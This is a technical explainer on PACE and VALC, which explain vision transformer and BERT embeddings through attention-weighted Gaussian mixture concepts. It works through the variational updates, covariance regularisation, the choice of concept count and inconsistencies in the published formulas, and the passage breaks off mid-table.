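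The parameter $\alpha$ in line 1 has one entry per concept. With two concepts and $\alpha=(1,1)$, every split between them is equally likely. With (10, 10), most images have a fairly even split, and with (0.1, 0.1), most consist almost entirely of one concept. Wang and colleagues rely on this prior to make explanations sparse, with most entries of $\theta_m$ near zero. A Dirichlet prior favours sparse vectors only when the entries of $\alpha$ are below 1, and the paper doesn't report the values used.

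Line 3 is shorthand for raising the Gaussian density to a power, as in VALC. It can't be taken literally, because with $J=197$ and an attention weight of 0.2 it would call for 39.4 draws, and separate draws would produce different vectors, whereas the transformer computes only one. Raising the density to this power counts one heavily attended patch as if about 39 independent patches had produced identical vectors, so the model's uncertainty about that patch is smaller than a single observation justifies.

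Giving each image its own proportions changes how a patch is assigned when it fits two concepts equally well. If the concepts are equally common across the dataset, a Gaussian mixture gives each a probability of 0.5. If the image's own proportions are 0.8 and 0.1, the odds become eight to one, and the first concept gets 0.89. (PACE uses a slightly different quantity in place of the proportions, because it has only a distribution over $\theta_m$, but the effect is similar.) The patch then adds to the first concept's share of the image, which makes the next ambiguous patch more likely to join it. This feedback helps if the first assignment was right, but it makes a wrong one harder to undo.

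Tests on text give some evidence that a model of this kind improves on k-means. Wang and colleagues compared VALC with CETopic, which compresses BERT's sentence embeddings to fewer dimensions and clusters them with k-means. They trained a logistic regression to recover the prediction from each method's concepts. On a collection of newsgroup posts, its accuracy was 89.8 per cent with VALC and 79.2 per cent with CETopic. On M10, a set of very short documents, it was 99.5 and 96.4 per cent, and on BBC news stories both methods reached 100. A second test removed concepts from the embeddings to see how far accuracy would rise. CETopic did slightly better on the BBC stories and slightly worse on the other two datasets. VALC has no label term, so its advantage can't come from using the labels. But CETopic also reduces the number of dimensions and uses one vector per sentence, so the comparison doesn't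 isolate the effect of the covariances or the separate proportions.

### The training loop

Computing the exact probabilities of $\theta_m$ and all the $z_{mj}$ given the data is infeasible, because every patch in an image depends on every other through $\theta_m$. PACE uses variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one and adjusts it to fit as closely as possible. The simpler distribution treats the image's proportions and each patch's concept as independent. It has a Dirichlet distribution with pseudo-counts $\gamma_m$ for the image and probabilities $\phi_{mj}$ for each patch. PACE maximises a lower bound of the same kind as the one in EM, and Wang and colleagues give this loop:

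1. For every training image, update $\phi_m$ and $\gamma_m$ with the concepts held fixed.
2. Update all the centres and covariances with the assignments held fixed.
3. Repeat for $T$ epochs (passes through the training set).

For the second step, only part of the bound depends on $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$:

$$\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}\Big[-\tfrac12(e_{mj}-\mu_k)^T\Sigma_k^{-1}(e_{mj}-\mu_k)-\tfrac12\log|\Sigma_k|\Big].$$

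Setting the derivative with respect to $\mu_k$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}(e_{mj}-\mu_k)=0.$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma_k$ removes the covariance and leaves a weighted mean:

$$\mu_k=\frac{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}e_{mj}}{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}}.$$

The same procedure for $\Sigma_k$ gives the weighted spread around that mean:

$$\Sigma_k=\frac{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}(e_{mj}-\mu_k)(e_{mj}-\mu_k)^T}{\sum_{m,j}\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}}.$$

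The terms for the label and for altered copies contain neither $\mu_k$ nor $\Sigma_k$. They influence the concepts only by changing the assignments $\phi_{mjk}$.

The four patches from earlier, at 0, 1, 4 and 5, have rounded assignments to the left concept of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. We assume their attention weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Patch | Assignment | Attention | Weight | Weight × patch | Weight × patch² |
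|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.13 |

The new centre is 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69, and the new variance is 1.13 / 0.65 − 0.69² = 1.26. With equal attention, which amounts to an ordinary Gaussian mixture, the centre would be 1.05 and the variance 2.15.

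Attention also affects the right-hand concept. Its assignments are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, so equal attention would give a centre of 3.95 and the same variance of 2.15. With the attention weights, the centre is 3.29 and the variance rises to 3.12. The patch at 0 belongs to this concept with a probability of only 0.1, but it gets four times the attention of the patch at 5, so it has nearly half that patch's weight. A heavily attended patch can therefore distort concepts it hardly belongs to, which is another reason to look for artefacts in the attention weights before fitting.

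Wang and colleagues list one update of $\phi_m$ and $\gamma_m$ per image and epoch in their algorithm, but elsewhere they describe repeating these updates until they settle, so the intended number is unclear. They also report using Adam, a gradient-based optimiser, with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001. The formulas for the centres and covariances don't need a learning rate, so Adam presumably fits the parameters that link concepts to labels and to altered copies. Because the updates for those two terms use approximations, each round is no longer guaranteed to improve the bound. Recording the bound after every epoch is still useful, because repeated falls may mean the implementation has an error.

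The formulas sum over all training images before each update, whereas neural network software usually works through small batches. For VALC, Wang and colleagues therefore use a moving average that, for example, combines 90 per cent of the old centre with 10 per cent of the current batch's estimate. As printed, the average weights each batch by its size rather than by how much of the concept it contains. If a concept is missing from a batch, the batch estimate is the default value from the prior, and the centre still moves 10 per cent of the way towards it. After ten such batches, 35 per cent of the centre's original distance from the default remains. Keeping a running total of the weights for each concept avoids this drift.

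### Whether there are enough patches

Fitting 100 full-covariance concepts means estimating nearly 30 million parameters from a limited number of tokens. The bird dataset CUB has 5,994 training images with 197 tokens each, or about 1.18 million tokens in total. If these were divided evenly, each concept would get about 11,800.

This is enough to compute a covariance but not always enough to compute it well. Attention also reduces the number that really counts. A common measure of the effective number of patches is

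$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of patch $i$, here $\phi_{mjk}a_{mj}$. It equals the actual number when all the weights are the same. For the left concept in the example it is 2.7 with equal attention and 2.2 with the attention weights. If a tenth of a concept's patches received half of its attention, 11,800 patches would count as about 4,250.

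To see how much the number matters, suppose a concept's true variance is 1 in every direction. By chance, the estimated variance will be too small in some directions and too large in others. Random matrix theory gives the approximate range of these estimates when the patches are independent. The last column of the table shows the average squared Mahalanobis distance of new patches from the concept, which would be 768 if the estimate were perfect.

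| Effective patches | Smallest estimated variance | Largest estimated variance | Mean squared distance of new patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,800 | 0.55 | 1.58 | 822 |
| 4,250 | 0.33 | 2.03 | 938 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 3.52 | 3,342 |

The weighted average of this squared distance over the training patches is always exactly 768, however bad the estimate, because the covariance is computed from the same patches. A simple check is to compute the same weighted average over patches from held-out images and compare it with 768. A concept with a much higher average fits its training patches too tightly, so on new images some patches that belong to it will be assigned to broader concepts.

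Covariance estimates are least reliable for rare concepts. CUB has about 30 training images for each of its 200 classes, so a concept that represents the beak of one species and covers two patches per image has about 60 patches. The covariance matrix of 60 vectors has nonzero variance in at most 59 of the 768 directions, so it is singular. With soft assignments, other patches add tiny amounts of variance in the remaining directions, which may make the matrix technically invertible but still unusable in practice. Patches from the same photograph also resemble each other, so even 1,000 patches from 30 images carry less information than the 1,000 independent patches assumed in the table.

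Fitting can make the problem worse. If a concept's centre sits exactly on one patch, the density there increases without limit as the concept's variance shrinks. Dividing the standard deviation by 10 in all 768 directions multiplies the density by $10^{768}$. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and an unrestricted fit can make it enormous by fitting one concept to a single patch.

### Restricting the covariance

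Several methods can prevent this, but each loses some information about a concept's shape. Here is how many covariance entries each method has for 100 concepts.

| Form | Entries for 100 concepts |
|---|---|
| Full | 29,529,600 |
| Low-rank plus diagonal, 10 directions | 840,300 |
| One full covariance shared by all concepts | 295,296 |
| Full, after PCA to 50 dimensions | 127,500 |
| Diagonal | 76,800 |

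A diagonal covariance keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets the covariances between coordinates to zero. It takes the least compute and is much less likely to fail numerically, but it loses how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The point (1, 1) follows the correlation and has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.05, while (1, −1) goes against it and has a squared distance of 20. With a diagonal covariance, both points have a squared distance of 2.

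The low-rank form is a compromise that sets $\Sigma_k=L_kL_k^T+D_k$, where $L_k$ has a few columns and $D_k$ is diagonal. The columns of $L_k$ describe the main directions of spread, and $D_k$ represents the remaining spread as independent noise. The user has to choose the number of columns, and each update needs an iterative procedure to fit $L_k$ and $D_k$ instead of a single formula.

If all concepts share one covariance, it is estimated from every patch, so having few patches is no longer a particular problem for rare concepts. However, sharing removes the differences in width between concepts, which are a large part of the reason for modelling covariance.

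Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance $S_k$ with a simple target, such as a sphere with the same average variance:

$$\Sigma_k=(1-\lambda)S_k+\lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S_k)}{d}\,I.$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}(S_k)$, is the sum of the variances. With $d=2$ and $\lambda=0.1$, shrinkage changes variances of 4 and 0 to 3.8 and 0.2. It keeps the directions of the spread but makes every concept rounder than its data. One can choose the $\lambda$ that gives the highest likelihood on held-out images.

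VALC has a form of shrinkage built in. Wang and colleagues put a Normal-Inverse-Wishart prior on each concept, a standard prior for a Gaussian's centre and covariance, specifically to avoid overfitting and singular matrices. Its effect on the centre is

$$\mu_k=\frac{\kappa_0\mu_0+n_k\tilde\mu_k}{\kappa_0+n_k},$$

where $\tilde\mu_k$ is the weighted mean from the data, $n_k$ is the concept's total virtual count, $\mu_0$ is a default centre and $\kappa_0$ is the number of patches that the default is worth. The covariance gets a similar correction. They had good reason to add it. M10 has 8,355 documents with an average of 5.9 words, so with 100 concepts there are only about 490 words per concept, fewer than BERT's 768 dimensions.

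Once this prior is added to PACE, the factor $J$ in the attention weights no longer cancels out of the centres and covariances. If the weights are $a_{mj}$, the 5,994 images in CUB have a total count of at most 5,994, or an average of 60 per concept. A default centre that counts as 100 patches then determines 63 per cent of the average concept's centre. If the weights are $Ja_{mj}$, the average concept has a count of 11,800 and the default determines less than 1 per cent. VALC's formula for the covariance also contains an error. Its denominator is $\nu_0+n_k-K-1$, where $\nu_0$ sets the strength of the prior, but the mean of an inverse-Wishart distribution has the dimension $d$ in place of the number of concepts $K$. With $\nu_0=770$ and $n_k=1{,}000$, the correct denominator is 1,001 and the printed one is 1,669, so the covariance comes out 40 per cent too small.

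A variance floor, such as the small constant on the diagonal mentioned earlier, is cruder, and its value can affect which patches are assigned to a concept. A direction with variance 0.000001 adds 6.9 to the log-density at the concept's centre, so 700 such directions add more than 4,800. With a floor of 0.001, they add half as much. If the assignments change noticeably when the floor changes, the concept has too few patches for a full covariance.

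Reducing the embeddings with PCA first makes every concept's covariance easier to estimate. In 50 dimensions, 1,000 patches are plenty, since new patches have an average squared distance of about 53, compared with 50 for a perfect estimate. However, PCA may drop directions that separate the concepts.

### Which form PACE uses, and what it costs

In the PACE paper, Wang and colleagues define $\Sigma_k$ as a full $d$ by $d$ matrix and give the update for a full covariance. They don't mention a prior, a variance floor or any other safeguard. The three photographic datasets have 5,994 to 8,144 training images each, so the rarer concepts probably needed some safeguard, and the implementation may well differ from the formulas. Wang and colleagues don't settle this in either the PACE or the VALC paper, but in both they name the same public repository and say that code will "soon be available". The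 code would show whether the implementation stores each covariance as a matrix or as a vector of 768 variances, and whether it adds a constant before inverting.

The reported running time doesn't show whether the covariances are full or diagonal either. Wang and colleagues trained PACE on a single A5000, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, in no more than a day for all four datasets. For CUB, the embeddings take up 3.6 GB in single precision, the assignments 0.5 GB and 100 full covariances 0.24 GB, so everything fits on the card. Updating the full covariances once needs about 70 trillion multiplications. Such a card can do at most roughly 10 trillion a second, so each update takes seconds or perhaps minutes. Diagonal covariances would need 768 times fewer multiplications, but even full ones could be updated many hundreds of times in a day.

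In either form, the determinant can be far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. If all 768 variances are 0.01, for example, it is $10^{-1536}$. An implementation should therefore compute the logarithm of the determinant directly, usually from a Cholesky factorisation, which writes the covariance as a triangular matrix times its transpose.

### Starting values, empty concepts and duplicates

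If every concept starts with the same centre and covariance, every patch belongs equally to all the concepts, and the updates for the embeddings never separate the concepts. The starting values therefore have to differ, and they also influence which local optimum the fit reaches. Wang and colleagues don't say how they initialise PACE. VALC's algorithm takes initialised concepts as input, but the description of its loop doesn't include a method for initialising them.

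A common approach is to run k-means first and use its clusters for the initial centres and covariances. The k-means centres can themselves be initialised with k-means++, which picks a random vector as the first centre, then picks each further vector with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. This spreads the centres out but also favours outliers, so removing the high-norm patches first is even more important with k-means++.

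During fitting, a concept can lose nearly all its patches. An empty cluster in k-means has no defined mean, while in PACE the concept's total weight approaches zero and its covariance collapses around the remaining patches. The usual repair is to restart the concept elsewhere, for example by splitting the widest one. Restarting it at the worst-fitting patch is also common, but that patch is often an artefact. Weak concepts can be identified by listing each concept's total weight, effective number of patches and number of contributing images. For example, a concept with 2,000 patches from only three photographs probably describes those photographs rather than a more general visual pattern.

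Duplicates are harder to notice. If two concepts have the same centre and covariance, they can divide their patches between them in any proportion and describe the embeddings exactly as well as a single concept would. The likelihood of the embeddings therefore gives no reason to separate or merge them. In the explanation, a feature that covers 40 per cent of an image may appear as two concepts with 20 per cent each, and a reader could overlook both. To find duplicates, compare the centres of each pair in Mahalanobis distance and compare the covariances too, since a narrow concept can share its centre with a broad one. If two concepts with weights $n_1$ and $n_2$ turn out to be the same, the merged centre is their weighted mean and the merged covariance is

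$$\frac{n_1\Sigma_1+n_2\Sigma_2}{n_1+n_2}+\frac{n_1n_2}{(n_1+n_2)^2}(\mu_1-\mu_2)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^T.$$

A user should also fit the model several times from different starting values and match the concepts between runs. Wang and colleagues note that PACE is deterministic after training, so the same image always gets the same explanation. A second training run could still produce different concepts, and they don't report how much the concepts vary between runs. A concept that appears in only one of five runs is weak evidence about the vision transformer.

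### Choosing the number of concepts

Wang and colleagues used 100 concepts for every dataset because, in preliminary tests, smaller numbers missed significant concepts and larger numbers produced redundant ones. They give no figures for these tests. They also wanted to match the number used by CRAFT, a rival method that finds concepts by factorising a network's activations. But CRAFT needs separate training for each class, while PACE's 100 concepts cover the whole dataset, which on CUB means one concept for every two species. For VALC, Wang and colleagues chose 100 again, this time to match two text-clustering methods, and justified it in nearly the same words.

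Their synthetic dataset shows why one value of $K$ is unlikely to suit every case. Its images contain patches of red, yellow, green or blue on a black background, so there are four intended concepts, or five with the background. With $K=100$, at least 95 concepts must be empty, duplicates or finer divisions, such as blends between colours. They show the top four, which match the four colours. Describing the others would have been informative, since this is the only dataset where the right number is known.

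Information criteria offer a more systematic choice. They reward a higher likelihood and penalise each additional parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for a model with maximum likelihood $\hat L$, $p$ parameters and $n$ observations is

$$\text{BIC}=-2\log\hat L+p\log n,$$

and lower values are better. The Akaike criterion (AIC) uses $2p$ as the penalty. One extra concept with a full covariance adds 296,065 parameters, made up of 768 for the centre, 295,296 for the covariance and one for its share. With CUB's 1.18 million tokens, BIC accepts the concept only if it raises the log-likelihood by about 2.07 million. If it takes over 1 per cent of the patches, each of them has to gain about 175. A new concept achieves that if its standard deviation is about a fifth smaller in every direction than that of the concept it replaces.

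With diagonal covariances, an extra concept adds only 1,537 parameters, and each of those patches has to gain just 0.9. BIC will therefore select far more concepts with diagonal covariances than with full ones on the same data. The number depends on the shape the user allows a concept to have, so neither count is the true number of concepts in the vision transformer.

Both criteria also assume independent observations, and neighbouring patches aren't independent. BIC's usual justification doesn't hold for mixtures, and PACE provides only a lower bound on the likelihood. A more direct method is to fit several values of $K$ and compare the likelihood on held-out images. The data has to be split by image, because having patches from the same photograph in both halves would hide overfitting. The held-out likelihood may still be highest with more concepts than a person can inspect, so the user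 may reasonably stop earlier, when additional concepts no longer recur between runs.

Wang and colleagues name the fixed number of concepts as a limitation and suggest a nonparametric version that would determine the number automatically. The standard tool for this is the Dirichlet process, which can generate each concept's share by breaking a stick of length 1. The first concept gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on without end. A parameter $c$ controls the size of the pieces, and with $c=1$ each break takes half of the remainder on average. A hierarchical version lets all images share one set of concepts while each image has its own proportions, as PACE requires.

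The user still has to choose $c$ or put a prior on it. In the plain version, 1.18 million draws produce about 15 clusters on average with $c=1$ and about 117 with $c=10$, before the data have any influence. The data can override these averages, but extra clusters aren't always separate concepts. If a concept's true cloud is curved or lopsided, one Gaussian can't fit it, and with enough patches the model will cover it with several. The number of learned concepts then keeps growing with the dataset, even though the vision transformer hasn't changed.

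## Matching a new image's patches to the concepts

After training, the centres and covariances stay fixed. To explain a new image, PACE finds the image's patch assignments $\phi_{mj}$ and its image-level concept vector $\theta_m$. Each depends on the other, so PACE starts from a guess and updates the two in turn until neither changes.

### The two updates

Let $D_{mjk}^2$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from patch $j$ of image $m$ to concept $k$, and let $w_{mj}$ be the patch's virtual count. For VALC, Wang and colleagues give updates that amount to

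$$\phi_{mjk}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{|\Sigma_k|^{1/2}}\exp\!\Big[\Psi(\gamma_{mk})-\tfrac12 D_{mjk}^2\Big],\qquad \gamma_{mk}=\alpha_k+\sum_{j}w_{mj}\,\phi_{mjk}.$$

The sign $\propto$ means that each patch's values sum to 1 after rescaling. PACE's version of the first formula puts the attention weight in a different place and adds terms for the predicted label and the altered copy of the image.

The second formula computes a count for each concept, which starts at $\alpha_k$. Every patch then adds its virtual count, divided among the concepts according to its assignment. *Hybrid Variational/Gibbs Collapsed Inference in Topic Models* (2012) gives the same rule for ordinary topic models, which add the expected number of words in each topic to the prior.

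The whole procedure has six steps.

1. Run the vision transformer on the image, then compute the virtual counts, all the squared distances and the logarithms of the determinants.
2. Give every concept the same pseudo-count, $\alpha + S/K$, where $S$ is the sum of the virtual counts.
3. Update $\phi_{mj}$ for every patch.
4. Update $\gamma_m$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no pseudo-count changes by more than, say, a thousandth of the total.
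6. Divide $\gamma_m$ by its sum. The result is the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, which serves as $\theta_m$.

Wang and colleagues don't give starting values for PACE, so step 2 uses the usual ones from topic modelling. Their list of steps also swaps two equation numbers, citing the formula for $\phi$ where it updates $\gamma$ and the formula for $\gamma$ where it updates $\phi$, so a programmer should go by the formulas.

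Step 1 takes nearly all the computation. With full covariances, comparing 196 patches with 100 concepts takes about 6 billion multiplications, but this is done only once per image because the distances don't change during the loop. In 768 dimensions, a typical patch has a squared distance of about 768 from its own concept, and $e^{-384}$ is about $10^{-167}$, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic. Double precision can represent that value, but not $e^{-768}$, the value for a concept at twice the squared distance. An implementation should therefore work with logarithms and subtract the largest from each before exponentiating.

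The second formula also applies to part of an image. For VALC, Wang and colleagues get a concept vector for a phrase by summing over only the words in that phrase. Similarly, summing over the patches inside a box around a bird's head would give the concepts of the head, although $\alpha$ has more influence on a small region than on the whole image.

### What the digamma terms do

If the image's concept shares were known, the first formula would contain $\log\theta_{mk}$, as it does in a Gaussian mixture. PACE has only a distribution over the shares, so it uses the average of $\log\theta_{mk}$ under that distribution:

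$$\mathbb{E}[\log\theta_{mk}]=\Psi(\gamma_{mk})-\Psi\Big(\sum_{l}\gamma_{ml}\Big).$$

Here $\Psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The second term is the same for every concept, so rescaling the assignments cancels it.

The average of a logarithm is always below the logarithm of the average. The gap is widest for concepts with little evidence, because their share might be close to zero, where the logarithm is very negative. The effect is clearest when we compare a concept's pseudo-count $\gamma$ with $e^{\Psi(\gamma)}$, the factor that multiplies the concept's density.

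| Pseudo-count | Factor |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.50 |
| 2 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 |

For large pseudo-counts, applying the digamma function has the same effect as subtracting about a half from the pseudo-count. For pseudo-counts below 1, it penalises a concept much more than using the pseudo-count directly would.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose concept 1 has its centre at (0, 0) and variance 1 in both directions. Concept 2 has its centre at (3, 0), with variance 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, so it is long and flat. Both covariance matrices have determinant 1, so only the distances matter. The image has two patches, at (1.4, 0) and (1.4, 1). Both are closer to the centre of concept 1 in Euclidean distance.

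With equal pseudo-counts for the two concepts, the first update of $\phi$ gives these probabilities.

| Patch | Squared distance to concept 1 | Squared distance to concept 2 | Probability of concept 1 | Probability of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0) | 1.96 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| (1.4, 1) | 2.96 | 4.64 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The patch at (1.4, 0) goes mostly to concept 2, whose horizontal standard deviation is 2. The other patch is only one unit higher, but that is two vertical standard deviations for concept 2, so it goes mostly to concept 1.

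Now let the virtual counts be 1.5 for the patch at (1.4, 0) and 0.5 for the patch at (1.4, 1), with $\alpha = 0.1$ for both concepts. The pseudo-counts are

$$\gamma_1=0.1+1.5\times0.34+0.5\times0.70=0.96,\qquad \gamma_2=0.1+1.5\times0.66+0.5\times0.30=1.24,$$

and dividing by their sum of 2.2 gives a mean $\theta$ of about (0.44, 0.56).

The loop hasn't settled yet, although its current result looks like a reasonable explanation of an image with one patch of each kind. The digamma values of the pseudo-counts 0.96 and 1.24 are −0.64 and −0.24, so the next round multiplies the odds of concept 2 by 1.50, even though its pseudo-count is only 1.29 times as large. This increases concept 2's pseudo-count, which raises its odds again in the following round.

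| Round | (1.4, 0): probability of concept 2 | (1.4, 1): probability of concept 2 | Mean $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.30 | (0.44, 0.56) |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.39 | (0.36, 0.64) |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.53 | (0.27, 0.73) |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | (0.17, 0.83) |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | (0.08, 0.92) |
| Settled | 1.00 | 1.00 | (0.05, 0.95) |

So the final explanation assigns both patches to concept 2, including the one that fits concept 1 better. If the loop starts with nearly all the weight on concept 1, it settles on concept 1 instead, with a mean $\theta$ of (0.95, 0.05). Both results are consistent with the formulas, but the bound that the loop maximises is 0.57 higher for the one that favours concept 2, so a user who tried both starts would keep that one. PACE gives the same image the same explanation every time only because an implementation always starts from the same values.

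The small prior parameter causes much of this, because $\alpha = 0.1$ puts most of the prior probability on images that consist almost entirely of one concept. With $\alpha = 1$, the loop settles at about (0.42, 0.58), and each patch stays with the concept it fits better.

PACE's approximation adds to the problem because it treats the patches as independent. With only two patches, one can compute the exact probabilities by listing all four combinations. If both patches have a count of 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the patch at (1.4, 0) belongs to concept 2 with probability 0.49 and the patch at (1.4, 1) with probability 0.43. They share a concept with probability 0.90. So the patches probably belong together, but the two concepts are almost equally likely. The approximation can't represent this dependence. It assigns both patches to concept 1 and gives concept 2 a probability below 0.0001.

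A "collapsed" method from topic modelling, described in *On Smoothing and Inference for Topic Models* (2012), does better here. It removes the shares from the calculation and, in its simplest form, replaces the digamma factor with $\alpha$ plus the expected count from the other words. With Gaussian densities in place of word probabilities, it gives our two patches probabilities of 0.48 and 0.29 for concept 2.

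A real image has 196 patches, and most of them probably fit one concept so much better than the rest that the pseudo-counts hardly matter. The feedback matters for patches that fall between similar concepts, such as two shades of petal. For these patches, a probability of 0.99 may reflect the feedback more than how well the patch fits the concept.

### Where the attention weight belongs

PACE's printed update for $\phi$ doesn't follow from its printed objective. To see this, take the part of the objective that involves one patch. Leaving out the image index and the terms for the label and the altered copy, it is

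$$\sum_k\phi_{jk}\Big[\Psi(\gamma_k)-\Psi\Big(\sum_l\gamma_l\Big)+a_j\log\mathcal{N}(e_j\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)-\log\phi_{jk}\Big].$$

We maximise this subject to the condition that the $\phi_{jk}$ sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to $\phi_{jk}$ has the same value for every concept, so

$$\Psi(\gamma_k)+a_j\log\mathcal{N}(e_j\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)-\log\phi_{jk}=\text{constant}.$$

Solving for $\phi_{jk}$ and writing out the Gaussian density gives

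$$\phi_{jk}\;\propto\;|\Sigma_k|^{-a_j/2}\exp\!\Big[\Psi(\gamma_k)-\tfrac{a_j}{2}D_{jk}^2\Big].$$

The update that Wang and colleagues print is

$$\phi_{jk}\;\propto\;|\Sigma_k|^{-1/2}\exp\!\Big[\Psi(\gamma_k)-\tfrac{a_j}{2}D_{jk}^2\Big].$$

The attention weight multiplies the whole log-density in the derived version, but only the squared distance in the printed version, which leaves the determinant term unscaled.

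The printed update for $\gamma$ doesn't match the objective either. It multiplies each $\phi_{jk}$ by the attention weight $a_j$, but the derivative of the objective with respect to the pseudo-counts is zero when $\gamma_k=\alpha_k+\sum_j\phi_{jk}$, with no attention weight. This makes sense because the imagined process draws a single concept for each patch and only then repeats the embedding, so the repeats add no further draws from the image's shares.

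The attention weight does belong in the count if each virtual copy of a patch draws its own concept. The copies have the same embedding, so they can share one set of probabilities $\phi_{jk}$, just as *Hybrid Variational/Gibbs Collapsed Inference in Topic Models* lets repeated occurrences of a word in a document share theirs. The part of the objective for patch $j$ then becomes

$$w_j\sum_k\phi_{jk}\Big[\Psi(\gamma_k)-\Psi\Big(\sum_l\gamma_l\Big)+\log\mathcal{N}(e_j\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)-\log\phi_{jk}\Big].$$

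Now $w_j$ multiplies everything, so it has no effect on the best $\phi_{jk}$, while the pseudo-counts become $\alpha_k+\sum_jw_j\phi_{jk}$. These are VALC's printed updates. (The objective that Wang and colleagues write out for VALC again puts the weight on the density alone, so it doesn't lead to them.)

Other work with weighted points uses the same rule. *Training Gaussian Mixture Models at Scale via Coresets* (2017), which summarises a large dataset with a small weighted sample, computes the usual assignment probabilities and multiplies them by each point's weight. *Multimodal Continuous Visual Attention Mechanisms* (2021) fits a Gaussian mixture to image locations weighted by attention, and changes only the step that re-estimates the parameters.

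PACE's printed formula for $\phi$ can be justified under a different model. *EM Algorithms for Weighted-Data Clustering with Application to Audio-Visual Scene Analysis* (Gebru, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, 2015) points out that a Gaussian density raised to the power of a weight $w$ no longer integrates to 1. After rescaling, it is a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_k/w$. Its determinant contributes $w^{d/2}|\Sigma_k|^{-1/2}$, and the factor $w^{d/2}$ is the same for every concept, so the weight multiplies only the squared distance. In this model the weight measures how precisely a point was observed, not how many copies of it there are, so Gebru and colleagues leave it out when they compute each cluster's share of the data. They also divide each covariance by the sum of the assignments alone, whereas PACE divides by the sum of assignment times attention.

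| Version | Weight on the log-determinant | Weight on the squared distance | Patch's weight in the concept shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from PACE's objective | $a_j$ | $a_j$ | 1 |
| Printed for PACE | 1 | $a_j$ | $a_j$ |
| Each copy draws its own concept (VALC) | 1 | 1 | $w_j$ |
| Weight as precision (Gebru and colleagues) | 1 | $w_j$ | 1 |

PACE's printed updates therefore mix two models. The VALC version seems the best choice for an implementation because it is consistent with the formulas for the centres and covariances. It also separates what a patch looks like from how much it counts. Whether a patch resembles a petal, for example, shouldn't depend on how much attention it gets from the CLS token.

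### How much the difference matters

In two dimensions, the choice of formula might change a probability by a few hundredths. In 768 dimensions, it can decide every assignment. Suppose two concepts have the same centre, but the variance of the broad one is 10 per cent larger than that of the narrow one in all 768 directions. Half the difference in their log-determinants is

$$\tfrac12\times768\times\log 1.1\approx 36.6\text{ nats}.$$

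The determinant favours the narrow concept by nearly 37 nats. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a lead of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the full density, the distances offset the determinant's effect for a patch from the broad concept. Its squared distance averages 768 from the broad concept and 845 from the narrow one, which favours the broad concept by 38.4 nats. The broad concept therefore leads by 1.8 nats, or odds of about six to one.

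Multiplying only the squared-distance term by the average attention weight, 1/197, shrinks it from 384 nats to about 2, and shrinks the difference between the concepts from 38.4 nats to 0.2. The determinant still contributes 36.6 nats, so the narrow concept is favoured by odds of more than a million billion to one, whichever concept the patch came from.

The table gives the average lead of the correct concept in nats, so a negative number means the formula chooses the wrong one.

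| Formula | Patch from the broad concept | Patch from the narrow concept |
|---|---|---|
| Full density (VALC) | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Derived from PACE's objective, weight 1/197 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Printed for PACE, weight 1/197 | −36.4 | 36.4 |
| Printed for PACE, weight 0.2 | −28.9 | 29.6 |
| Printed for PACE, weight 5 | 155 | −138 |

With a weight of 1/197, the derived formula picks the right concept, but with a probability of only 0.502 (a difference of 0.009 nats). The last two rows use the count $Ja_{mj}$ from Wang and colleagues' text in the printed formula. The average weight is then 1, but few patches have exactly the average. A patch with a fifth of the average attention goes to the narrow concept and one with five times the average goes to the broad concept, so the assignment depends on the patch's attention and hardly at all on its content.

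Real concepts also differ in their centres, which can outweigh the determinant. In the published examples, the stems and petals of one flower belong to different concepts, which would be surprising if every patch were assigned to the narrowest concept. The code behind the published results may well use another formula, but anyone who implements PACE from the paper will probably have trouble with this step.

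### The prior and the scale of the counts

The size of $\alpha$ means nothing until one knows how large the virtual counts are. If the attention weights sum to 1, an image's counts sum to 197 with $Ja_{mj}$, the count in the text on PACE, and to 1 with $a_{mj}$, the count in its equations. With the same $\alpha$ for all concepts, a concept that no patch belongs to gets a share of

$$\frac{\alpha}{K\alpha+S}.$$

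Wang and colleagues measure sparsity as the proportion of entries in $\theta_m$ below $0.1/K$, which is 0.001 for 100 concepts. An unused concept falls below that threshold only if

$$\alpha<\frac{S}{9K}.$$

With $K=100$, $\alpha$ must therefore be below about 0.0011 if the counts sum to 1, and below about 0.22 if they sum to 197. The next table shows an example in which all of an image's patches belong to one concept with certainty.

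| $\alpha$ | Counts sum to 1: used concept | Counts sum to 1: each unused concept | Counts sum to 197: used concept | Counts sum to 197: each unused concept |
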